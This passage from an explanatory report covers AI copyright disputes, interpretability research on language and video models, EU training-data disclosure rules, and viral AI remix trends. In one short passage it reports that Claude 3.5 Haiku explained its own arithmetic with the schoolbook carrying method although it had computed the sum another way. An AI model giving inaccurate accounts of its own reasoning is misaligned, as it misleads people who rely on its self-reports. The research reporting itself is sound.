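The comparison is ingenious, but access normally means an opportunity to see the work. A company that downloaded a photograph for training had that opportunity whether or not the photograph affected a particular output. At most, the counterfactual picture helps show whether copying explains the resemblance. Even then, the conditions don't amount to a clean room if other copies of the photograph were still in the training data.

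James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more modest conclusion in MIT's account, which is that courts will need other methods to decide whether a resemblance is due to copying or coincidence. They could have used reliable attribution, but the study gives reason to think it will fail for the models that matter. Gifford thinks companies should use the technique to show that their outputs are not derivatives of any one person's work. They could generate pictures repeatedly and keep only those with a small radius. Melcher thinks this would turn the scale of the data collection into a legal defense. Dai himself tells Yavuz it is ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

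Yavuz points out that the shield would not protect a company from claims about the training itself, because those concern what the company did with the works, not what the model later produced. It would also be less useful against artists who acted together. Dai concedes that if every artist withdrew their work, the model would not exist. This is the legal version of the case of the m pictures, since no claimant alone can show a loss of function, but all of them together can show a total loss.

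Melcher advises artists to rely less on side-by-side comparisons and more on evidence of lost income. Two federal judges disagreed about the lost-income argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that copyright does not protect authors from competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that the harm from a flood of competing works would often decide such cases, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument properly.

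Credit can follow different rules from infringement. *Diffusing the Creator* (2023) criticises treating creatorship as all or nothing and develops an alternative. A licensing scheme could likewise pay a whole group of artists for a style without deciding which of them influenced a given picture. Melcher argues in Kaptur that any such scheme needs records, made before training, of what a company took and what it licensed, because a finished model does not contain that information. Dai and Gifford's exact method also has to begin before training. They could switch off the parts trained on Campin's work only because they had built the model in parts and knew which ones those were.

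## What inspecting a model shows, and what developers do not disclose

Someone who has a finished model but no record of its training data can still study how the model computes. As a network runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the activations represent and how the network uses them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a strict standard for such explanations. Each must identify specific parts of the network, show how they work together, predict the model's behaviour on new examples, and be confirmed by experiments in which researchers change those parts.

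### Finding features

A single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more concepts than it has activations because each concept corresponds to a pattern across many activations (a "direction"), and these patterns overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but represents three concepts: water as (1, 0), rooftops as (−0.5, 0.87) and cameras as (−0.5, −0.87). Activations of (0.5, 0.87) could be the sum of one unit each of water and rooftops, or of two units each of water and rooftops plus one of cameras. Researchers prefer the description with fewer concepts because they assume that any one picture involves only a few of the concepts the network can represent.

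A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds such descriptions automatically. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) writes it in two lines:

h = S(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

Here x is the model's activations, and h has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than x has. The step S sets all but the largest entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from what remains, and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small. Each column of W_dec is then the direction of one feature.

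Researchers name a feature, for example "water", after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess, so they test it by suppressing or strengthening the feature while the model runs. If suppressing "water" removes the water from a generated image of a swimming pool but leaves the house behind the pool unchanged, the guess was probably right. Woodward's counterfactual account of explanation requires this kind of evidence.

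### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used 30 million features to build a replacement for part of the network, then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given prompt.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which the prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model writes one word at a time, the researchers expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, and they had set out to show that it did not plan ahead.

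The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the second line.

The team then changed these features in the original model and had it write the line again. The table combines Anthropic's account with one result from TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

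| Change inside the model | Last word of the second line |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit |
| "Rabbit" suppressed | habit |
| Rhymes with "it" suppressed | jaguar |
| "Green" added | green |

The line that ended in "green" made sense but no longer rhymed. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the ending, so that they suited "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break, and not at other words in the couplet.

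They also added "rabbit" or "green" to the model's activations in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. With "green" added, a couplet about moonlight ended with a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a "peaceful night". In a poem about rain, adding "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

When the researchers changed features active at the line break in the real model, it produced a different line. This is strong evidence that the ending depended on those features, but weaker evidence about how the model usually writes verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either their tools missed the features or the model did not select its rhyme in advance. Interventions can also push a network into unusual states. To make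 the model give synonyms instead of opposites, the team had to add the "synonym" features at six times their normal strength.

The rabbit case also shows how little can be inferred about a model's computation from its training objective. Because the model was trained to predict the next word, researchers at the company that trained it wrongly guessed that it would improvise its rhymes.

### How much of the computation researchers recover

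Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic gives no percentage, but says understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

Part of the loss comes from the replacement features, which do not reproduce the original activations exactly. The researchers put the difference into error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", one important step seemed to work by changing where attention went, and the method could not detect that step. This gap would also be a serious problem for any explanation of the cameraman's two right arms.

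### Inside image and video models

Image models, unlike text models, let researchers study a picture as it gradually forms. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a popular text-to-image model and mapped where each concept was active in the frame. These maps predicted the final layout surprisingly well before the first denoising step was complete.

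They then changed the features at different stages. Early changes could rearrange the scene, middle-stage changes could alter the style but not the layout, and late changes affected only small details of texture. If video models behave the same way, the position of the wave over miniature Miami would have been settled long before the water had any texture. He et al. found that later steps seldom correct a video model's first guess, which supports this.

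The extra arm is a harder case. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaic theory, tested only on very small pictures, suggests that a vague shape can sharpen into an extra limb late in the process. Tinaz and colleagues' results suggest looking earlier, for what produced the vague shape. A researcher with access to the right model could find when an "arm" feature became active in the wrong place, then suppress it at different steps.

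Other researchers study how a model represents the prompt. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) used 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose text encoder turns each prompt into about 1.3 million numbers. The researchers gave every concept its own block of features and kept some concepts from appearing together in any prompt. They could then combine those concepts by editing the blocks, without changing the image model. The combinations were new to the feature-finding network, but Stable Diffusion may have learned from many pictures that contained both concepts.

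Work on video began later. *EraseSAE* (September 2026) reports that no earlier study had applied sparse autoencoders to text-to-video diffusion models. The usual design flattens activations into a single list, which loses where and when something happens in a clip, so *EraseSAE* uses a version that preserves position. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how features develop from layer to layer, and that earlier methods chose by hand which layer to change.

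Both papers describe methods for stopping a model from producing a chosen concept. A successful erasure shows that the model relies on certain features to draw a gun, for example. The rabbit experiment was more specific and showed why one line ended as it did. An equivalent experiment on the Miami clip would have to follow many features across 50 denoising steps and thousands of positions.

### Why a mechanism does not identify its source

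Even with a complete description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet, researchers would not know whether the model learned to choose rhymes in advance from nursery rhymes, song lyrics or greeting cards. The weights store the result of training but do not record which example caused which adjustment.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that helps to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped to predict the minute at which a measurement would end, and in academic citations, where it helped to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Any of these kinds of text, as well as ordinary sums, could have contributed to the feature.

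Asking the model does not help either. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Internally, it had estimated the total, worked out the last digit separately and combined the two. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own method of doing it. A chatbot's account of which artists inspired its picture deserves at least as much suspicion.

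Different training sets can also lead to almost the same behaviour. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of celebrity photographs, and the models generated nearly identical faces from the same noise until they began to copy their training photographs. Someone who examined only what the models computed could hardly have told which set each was trained on.

To connect a mechanism with its source, researchers would have to combine the two kinds of experiment. They could retrain the model without rhyming verse and check whether the "rabbit" feature still became active at the line break. An influence function could in principle estimate the same effect, with V defined as the feature's strength. Both methods require the training data.

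### What the makers of video models have disclosed

OpenAI has not said whose videos it used to train its video model, Sora. beSpacific's *OpenAI won't say whose content trained its video tool* reproduces the opening of a Washington Post investigation, which reports that OpenAI's staff described feeding the system more online video, in more varied formats. For Google's Veo 3, NBC News' *Pikachu at war and Mario on the street* names YouTube as a source, but not the specific videos Google used. The Wan report gives only broad categories of sources.

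In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) say developers used to reveal more about their training data. They attribute the change to competition and a wish to avoid liability.

Journalists have therefore tried to infer the training data from the outputs. The Post ran dozens of tests on the first version of Sora, and Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* quotes the results. Simple requests such as "universal studios intro" produced close likenesses of studio logos, the Netflix series *Wednesday* and the game *Minecraft*. Some clips carried the marks of TikTok, Twitch or the National Basketball Association. Windows Central reports that TechCrunch drew a similar inference from clips that resembled *Super Mario Bros.*, *Call of Duty* and other games.

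A model that reproduces TikTok's watermark from a prompt of only a few words must have learned the design from material that showed it. But people repost TikTok clips on other sites, so the watermark does not show where OpenAI got the footage. The source of the *Wednesday* likeness is also unclear. Netflix told the Post that it had not provided content to OpenAI for training, Gizmodo reports, but OpenAI could have collected full episodes, trailers or fans' clips from elsewhere.

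404 Media argues that OpenAI struggles to block copyrighted characters because they are in Sora's training data. This explanation is convincing for a named character with a distinctive design, which a model could hardly invent from unrelated footage, but less so for a color palette or camera movement that thousands of sources may share.

A model's failure to produce a likeness proves even less about its training. Disney opted out of having its characters appear in Sora's videos, but as Gizmodo points out, blocking the outputs does not mean the model never learned from Disney's films.

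### What the European summaries contain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must cover, from the main training run to post-training.

| Material | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
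| Video, in total | Under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or over 1 million |
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Licensed collections | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, video or sound |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and a general description of the services it came from |
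| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |

The video bands are broad. A billion five-second clips last about 1.4 million hours, so a developer with that many would tick the same box as one with 100 million hours. Smaller companies can list fewer websites, and no company has to give the exact mix of sources or a list of works. A video site with millions of films and home movies would take up one line. If GLUMLOT's critics found such a site in a summary, they still would not know whether *The Holy Mountain* was among the videos.

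The summaries also leave out most material that a model receives while in use, such as a reference clip, unless the model learns from it. In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges that this material may significantly influence the output.

The Commission describes the form as a compromise between the public's interest in training data and developers' trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a website that is not on the list.

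Developers have been slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They graded four summaries from other developers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, an open family of language models from Switzerland, scored highest. The Phi-4 document scored 33% for transparency. Instead of disclosing whether Microsoft used public data, it stated that the company follows privacy law.

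Bria AI, whose image generator was trained only on licensed material, got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness, although the rules require it to disclose relatively little. The grades therefore measure how well a company filled in the form, not how easily an outsider could trace a picture to its training data.

By August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, the number of published summaries had grown to 39, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which estimates that about 20 models lacked one. At the end of the month, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame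 des informations* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them make video models.

California's law, AB 2013, also requires only general descriptions of datasets. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare it to an ingredient label. xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

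A lack of information about training data can decide a lawsuit. A Hungarian publisher sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that the articles had been used to train Gemini, so the questions about training were hypothetical. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' queries. A publisher can check a chatbot's answers for its articles, but it has no comparable way to check the training data.

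### Searching an open training set

A few developers release their training data along with the model. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo language models. Its OLMoTrace tool, published in 2025, searches the trillions of words and word pieces in that data for exact matches to phrases in an output. Within seconds, a user can see the matching phrases and open the training documents that contain them. As with pictures, a match does not prove that the output depended on that document.

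Researchers could measure copying by Stable Diffusion and by the video models trained on WebVid-10M only because the training data were public. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those tests on Sora, because its training data are not public.

Access to a model's weights is not enough to explain its output from its training. Alibaba published Wan's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can train a sparse autoencoder on its activations or suppress a feature while it generates a clip, but they cannot search the billions of images and videos Wan was trained on. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training data for Sora.

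### Unknowable, not yet known and withheld

Some questions about an output have no answer. If any of several pictures would have taught a model the same style, even a better tool could not identify a single source. No one can know which clip a prompt will produce before the software has drawn the random noise.

The two right arms are probably a different case. Researchers lack a method for summarising the calculation. They may develop one, though nobody has shown that a short and accurate summary always exists. Tracing outputs in very large models also requires better methods, because attribution decay limits what researchers can learn by removing single works.

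Finding out whether *The Holy Mountain* was in a particular training set requires no new science. Someone at the company could look it up if the company kept records. Developers of older models may not have those records, and the Commission lets developers of models released before August 2025 declare gaps where the information is unavailable or too burdensome to recover.

Whitmer and Rashkovich call AI training data "a black box", a phrase people more often use for the networks themselves. The data is opaque because developers do not disclose it. A developer may well be telling the truth when it says that nobody fully understands how its model works, but that does not answer the question of which films it downloaded.

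A disclosure law can help only with what companies withhold. The Commission is considering independent audits, disclosure in court and a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a work, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). With such a presumption, if records were missing, the company would have to prove that it had not used the work, rather than the artist having to prove that it had. The presumption would not show what, if anything, the model had learned from the work.

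## What the user, the source clip and the model each contribute to a remix

At least one important source of a remix is usually public. The gestures in a "Hotel Lobby" video, for example, come from Quavo and Takeoff's 2022 performance for *A COLORS SHOW*, a series in which musicians perform against a plain coloured backdrop, and anyone can watch it. Whoever uploaded the photographs knows what they show. Most of what a viewer sees can therefore be traced to one input or another without access to the training data.

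### The "Hotel Lobby" videos

In the original, the two rappers stand in front of a bright orange background and trade verses at a single hanging microphone. Complex reports that a version with two cats in their place spread in early September 2026 and that hundreds of thousands of others followed. The easiest way to make one, according to XXL's *Viral AI Trend Puts Celebrities, Animals and More* (2026), is to upload two front-facing photographs to an app such as Starrd, which already has the performance as a template. Starrd charged $5 for 15 seconds of video, and other people gave away templates for the editing program CapCut.

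The trend resembles a controlled experiment, because people kept the performance fixed and changed only the photographs. The faces changed with the photographs, while the orange room, gestures, lip movements and sound stayed the same. Under Woodward's account of explanation, this means that the faces depend on the photographs and the rest depends on the clip. The test costs a few dollars because it doesn't require retraining the model, which would take months of computation.

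The user also chooses the pair. XXL found Walter White and Jesse Pinkman, the drug makers of the television series *Breaking Bad*, funny in these roles because the lyrics refer to drugs. That joke comes from the user's choice, not from the photographs, the performance or the model.

The model supplies what the inputs leave out. A front-facing photograph does not show the face from the side or halfway through a word, and a photograph of a cat does not show a paw making a rapper's hand gesture. The model generates the missing details from what it learned in training about faces, fur and movement, and fits the new performers into the scene.

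Some "Hotel Lobby" videos are made without a source clip. Tom's Guide's *What is the 'Hotel Lobby' AI trend* gives a prompt to use with two photographs. The prompt describes a burnt-orange studio, a microphone hanging from the ceiling and a fixed camera, but specifies the movement only as "subtle rhythmic body movement, hand gestures". The setting comes from this written description of the COLORS set, and the model has to generate the gestures. If they closely matched Takeoff's, the likely explanation would be that his performance was in the training data. This is quite possible, since the original has more than 123 million views on YouTube, according to REVOLT's *Victoria Monét and Quavo celebrate shared album release date*. Two videos that look alike may therefore depend on the same performance in different ways, one through an uploaded clip and the other through training or a description.

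The format doesn't need a model. On 1 October, Quavo and the singer Victoria Monét performed it on camera, and she captioned the result "No AI".

### How motion transfer and character replacement work

*Wan-Animate* (2025) describes a system that Alibaba built on its Wan video model. The system has two modes. Motion transfer makes the person in a photograph move like the performer in a clip and keeps the photograph's background. Character replacement keeps the clip's background and puts the person from the photograph in the performer's place.

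For both, a program marks the performer's joints in every frame to produce a moving stick figure. In motion transfer, the software then adjusts the stick figure to the new body. If the performer's forearm is 60 pixels long and the character's is 45, it multiplies the forearm's length by 0.75 throughout the clip. The autoencoder compresses the stick figures as it does ordinary video, and the software adds them to the noisy clip at the matching positions. This gives the network information about where each limb belongs at every denoising step.

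A stick figure leaves out most facial movement, so the system handles expressions separately. It crops the face from each frame, compresses it to a short list of numbers, and feeds them into 8 of the network's 40 layers through cross-attention. The numbers could also encode the performer's looks, which would then show up in the result. To prevent this, the team rescaled and recoloured the cropped faces and added noise to them during training, which obscured people's appearance but kept their expressions recognisable.

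The character's photograph enters as an extra frame that the network must leave unchanged. The network can use this frame while removing noise from the others, and the software discards it at the end.

Character replacement adds a mask. The software cuts the performer out of every frame and marks the surroundings with 1 for "keep" and the hole with 0 for "generate", so the network fills only the hole. A small add-on adapts the character's light and colour to the scene. To train it, the team used another program to place people from video clips on random backgrounds, which changed the light on them, and gave the network these pictures as the reference for the original clips.

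The team advises against adjusting the stick figure's proportions in this mode because the performer may be touching something in the scene. Without that adjustment, a character with a very different build can come out deformed. Written prompts have little effect in either mode, and the team recommends keeping the default text.

Commercial tools leave more to the user. The Kling Team's *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that represents body, face and hands separately. The system also has a component for the meaning of an action, such as a facepalm, which helps when an animal has to perform a human gesture. Users can change the clothing, scenery and camera movement with text.

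The Kling Team had people compare its results with those of three rivals on 150 picture-and-clip pairs. It divided the number of "better or same" verdicts by the number of "worse or same" verdicts, so a score of 1 means no overall preference.

| Kling compared with | Visual quality | Accuracy of body motion | Accuracy of expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamina | 3.33 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Wan-Animate | 6.43 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
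| Runway Act-Two | 8.00 | 3.32 | 4.50 |

With the first two rivals, people had a clear preference about how the video looked but hardly any about how well it followed the movement. This is consistent with the clip determining the movement and the model determining the rendering. But Act-Two did worse on both, so copying a movement well still takes a good model. The company ran this test on its own product.

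### Why a new dance can be remixed

The electronic act Gener8ion and the rapper Yung Lean released the single "Storm" in April 2026, with a video by the director Romain Gavras. Near the end, students at a boys' school perform a synchronised dance by the choreographer Damien Jalet. Wan-Animate's training data cannot have included this dance, because Alibaba described the model seven months earlier, but nothing in the method prevents it from transferring one dancer's movements to someone else.

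This is possible because the system learned how bodies and clothes look in a given pose and did not need to learn particular dances. During training, it received a picture of a person, along with the stick figure and face from a clip of that person, and had to reconstruct the clip. The user then supplies a sequence of poses, which can be entirely new. In the earlier formula, the dance belongs to the reference material r, so the training data D can predate it by years.

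The poses still have to be ones the network can render. The Kling Team added footage from high-speed cameras to its training data to help with rapid movement. Alibaba's team used only clips that each showed one person, which is poor preparation for a crowd where people pass in front of one another.

The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал explains how people make the "Storm" remixes with Higgsfield's software or similar tools. They upload the part of the video that starts at about 4:18, add a picture of a character, and ask the model to keep the choreography, camera and composition. They can replace either Yung Lean or the entire crowd.

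The model's contribution depends heavily on whom the user replaces. InsideHook notes that Yung Lean stands still while the others dance around him. If a mask-based tool replaces only him, the dancers remain as Gavras filmed them and the model generates none of the dance. If the user replaces the crowd, the model has to render every dancer, though they still follow Jalet's choreography.

InsideHook also reports that when the video came out, people in the technology business praised the sequence as proof that humans could do what AI could not. The AI remixes appeared some months later, but they are weak evidence against that view because none of them required a model to invent a dance.

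Users added more of their own to Drake's "Burning Bridges". According to The Source's *Drake's 'Burning Bridges' Becomes AI Playground* (2026), they took a passage of Drake gesturing towards the camera with a drink in his hand, and used tools such as Kling to transfer his movements to other figures. One video shows the television gangster Tony Soprano doing the dance in his bowling shirt, with three of his associates at the party. American football fans chose the quarterback Brock Purdy because he is known for being reserved, and connected the song's title with a teammate's quarrel with their club.

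The "Hotel Lobby" template has two places to fill, while a "Burning Bridges" remix can change the cast, clothes and scenery. Kling AI's *AI-generated cafe ideas* advertises a version that combines up to 15 images, videos and other references to guide appearance, action, camera work and setting. If a user supplies all of these, the model has little to do except make them fit together.

### Characters without a source clip

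The creatures known as "Italian brainrot", which spread on TikTok in early 2025, did not start from an existing performance. One of them, Tung Tung Tung Sahur, is a wooden drum with a face, arms and legs, holding a baseball bat. The Indonesian TikTok user Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, who posts as Noxa, made it with OpenAI's image model DALL-E in February 2025. The drum is a kentongan, which people in Indonesia beat to wake their neighbours for sahur, the meal before dawn during Ramadan, and "Tung Tung Tung" imitates its sound. In the video, a synthetic voice warns that the creature will visit anyone who ignores three calls to the meal.

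The drum, the name and the threat therefore came from Noxa and from Indonesian custom, and a speech program read the words aloud. DALL-E gave the drum its body, including the proportions, stare and wood grain. Only the original prompt could show whether Noxa asked for the bat or the model added it.

The name of Tralalero Tralala, a generated shark in trainers, is older than the picture. Internet users put the phrase, along with a vulgar Italian rhyme, into joke videos of the actor Dwayne Johnson in October 2023, and somebody paired it with the shark more than a year later. Many later characters also combined an animal, an object and a mock-Italian name. The image model contributed more here than in the "Hotel Lobby" videos because it had to draw a shark in shoes without a clip to follow, but people still chose what it should combine.

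### What models produce from very little

Some users give a model almost no usable direction. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines what the image generator Midjourney produces from ambiguous prompts and prompts it does not recognise. Midjourney repeatedly produced a few motifs with people, birds, clouds, trees and flowers. One of them, a woman with a bird where her hat should be, appeared for quite different prompts. Adding a style to the prompt changed the look of the picture but not its motif.

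A familiar word can have a similar effect. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how models depict abstract ideas, shows three pictures by GPT-Image-2 for "marriage" and three for "freedom". Rings and hearts recur in the pictures for "marriage", and open arms or released birds in those for "freedom". Other models depicted the same words differently, so a user can get more variety by changing models. Three pictures per word are too few to measure how often these images recur.

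Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, removed people from the process after the first prompt. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from the prompt, the model LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds. They chose 100 starting prompts that were as different as possible and ran each at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the wording of the descriptions is.

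One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across the 700 runs, the final descriptions were on average about 0.85 to 0.87 away from their starting prompts, on a scale where 0 means that the two texts' embeddings point in the same direction. Two different starting prompts were about 0.90 apart, so almost nothing of the original idea remained. Higher temperatures made the descriptions change more from round to round but led to much the same endings, such as lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial rooms.

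A loop can end this way even if neither model has a strong preference for lighthouses. Suppose that in each round any other picture turns into a lighthouse with probability 0.1, and a lighthouse turns into something else with probability 0.01. In the long run, the loop will show a lighthouse 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, whatever it started with. A run that starts with an otter has an 82% chance of showing a lighthouse after 20 rounds. The starting prompt loses its influence because each round depends only on the latest description. Longer runs by the same team are consistent with this. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that they sometimes switched to another stock motif after several hundred rounds.

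Hintze tells Scimex that the motifs probably come largely from the training data, because the pictures in it have in common "what we take pictures of". That is plausible, but the team did not test it by varying the training data. They tested 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%. Most of the variation was due to neither. A loop's results therefore cannot be attributed to the image model alone.

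The 12 dominant motifs that Hintze and colleagues report deserve some caution. They sorted the final descriptions into groups and used a rule of thumb to choose how many. The rule gave about 15 to 20 groups for most single temperatures but only 12 for all the temperatures together, although a collection cannot contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. Some groups are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The set-up may also have encouraged the glossy look, because the team instructed LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", and 50 words cannot preserve much detail. The team kept guidance, which usually reduces variety, at its default strength throughout.

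Other experiments found less complete convergence. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), loops started from photographs of six subjects. From the tenth round on, toilets appeared in fewer than 40% of the pictures from loops that had started with one. Fire hydrants faded in a similar way, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures generally had a similarity above 0.75 from the second round on. This shows that a loop stabilizes quickly, but not that loops with different starting points converge on the same thing.

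None of these loops included a person who could reject a lighthouse and ask for something else. Hintze and colleagues recommend keeping people involved to maintain variety, which is sensible given their results, although they did not test it.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Language models allow a more direct test of sameness, because researchers can ask many of them the same open question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests based on real users' questions, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted the answers into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote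 the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

Min-p, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or have learned from one another's output. They cannot check this because the companies do not disclose the details.

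Most of the random pairs of answers were to different questions, which helps explain why their similarities were only 0.1 to 0.2 and why 0.8 looks very high beside them. Any two descriptions of a slim iPhone case with a bold design will mention an iPhone, a slim fit and bold colours, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale and are not a matched comparison.

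Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Three of them had earlier made a similar argument, that many emergent abilities were a product of how researchers scored answers. They conclude that much of the reported sameness arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, though some of it remains after they allow for this. They also dispute the study's best-known example, in which nearly all the metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Four kinds of analysis, including one that labelled what each answer compared time to, contradicted this.

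The two teams also differ on the remedy. Jiang and colleagues want developers to preserve variety in training so that users don't have to find the right settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured variety, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. Both may be right, since a model that can give varied answers may still give similar ones to plain prompts. Comparing the models' answers with those of 50 people asked the same questions would show how much of the similarity is peculiar to models.

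### How much of the novelty was in the input

Listing what each source put into a remix is more useful than dividing the credit into percentages. A "Hotel Lobby" video requires all three sources (the photographs, the performance and the model), so Shapley's method would give each a third of the credit, no matter what it supplied.

| Case | From people using the tools | From an existing performance | Left to the model |
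|---|---|---|---|
| "Hotel Lobby", template | Choice of pair, photographs | Room, gestures, sound | Unseen angles, fit |
| "Hotel Lobby", written prompt | Choice of pair, photographs, description of the room | The idea for the room | Gestures, rendering of the room |
| "Storm", crowd replaced | Choice of characters, pictures | Dance, camera, composition | Appearance of the characters in motion |
| "Burning Bridges" | Cast, jokes, sometimes clothes and scenery | Gestures, song | Unseen angles, fit |
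| Tung Tung Tung Sahur | Drum, name, story | None | Body, face, surface |
| Picture and caption loop | First sentence | None | Nearly everything after a few rounds |

In the template version of "Hotel Lobby", almost everything a viewer would recognise was already in the input, and the main new element was a pairing the user chose. The same is true of "Storm", where even a model that renders the whole crowd adds no new steps. "Burning Bridges" remixes contain more that isn't in the source clip, but most of it came from users. With Tung Tung Tung Sahur, the input supplied the idea but little of the appearance, so there is a stronger case for crediting the model with part of the novelty.

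The loops are the only case where the input explains very little of the final picture. Their pictures may well be new in that they match no training example, but few people would find a stormy lighthouse surprising.

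## Why some generated clips spread

Cultural resonance is an audience's recognition of and response to a work, which people show by sharing, imitating and commenting on it. People might well send a friend a clip of a cat mouthing Takeoff's verse, at least if the friend knows the original, but few would send one of the stormy lighthouses from Hintze and colleagues' loops.

Resonance differs from quality, since viewers can admire a clip's lighting and forget it at once. It also differs from view count, which depends heavily on what a platform puts in people's feeds. Suppose one clip gets ten million views and 1,000 shares, while another gets 200,000 views and 20,000 shares. The first has 50 times as many views, but the second was shared 1,000 times as often per view. Resonance can also include disapproval. If Jeremy Carrasco is right that confusion and angry comments spread the Miami wave across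 Instagram, those comments were part of its resonance.

### What a model can learn about an audience

Training can supply much of what an audience recognises. A model that has learned from web video can draw famous characters and imitate familiar formats, such as the behind-the-scenes footage that the Miami clip parodies. It also learns something about past popularity, even without view counts, because people repost and copy what they like. A popular picture may therefore appear many times in the training data, and models learn repeated pictures best. Developers weaken this signal when they remove duplicates.

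Post-training on human ratings gives a model more direct information about taste. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind the video model Kling did this with a research model. The team used 12 video models to generate 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts, then arranged the clips into 182,000 pairs. Paid annotators judged which clip in each pair had better visual quality, better motion and a closer match to the prompt, with ties allowed.

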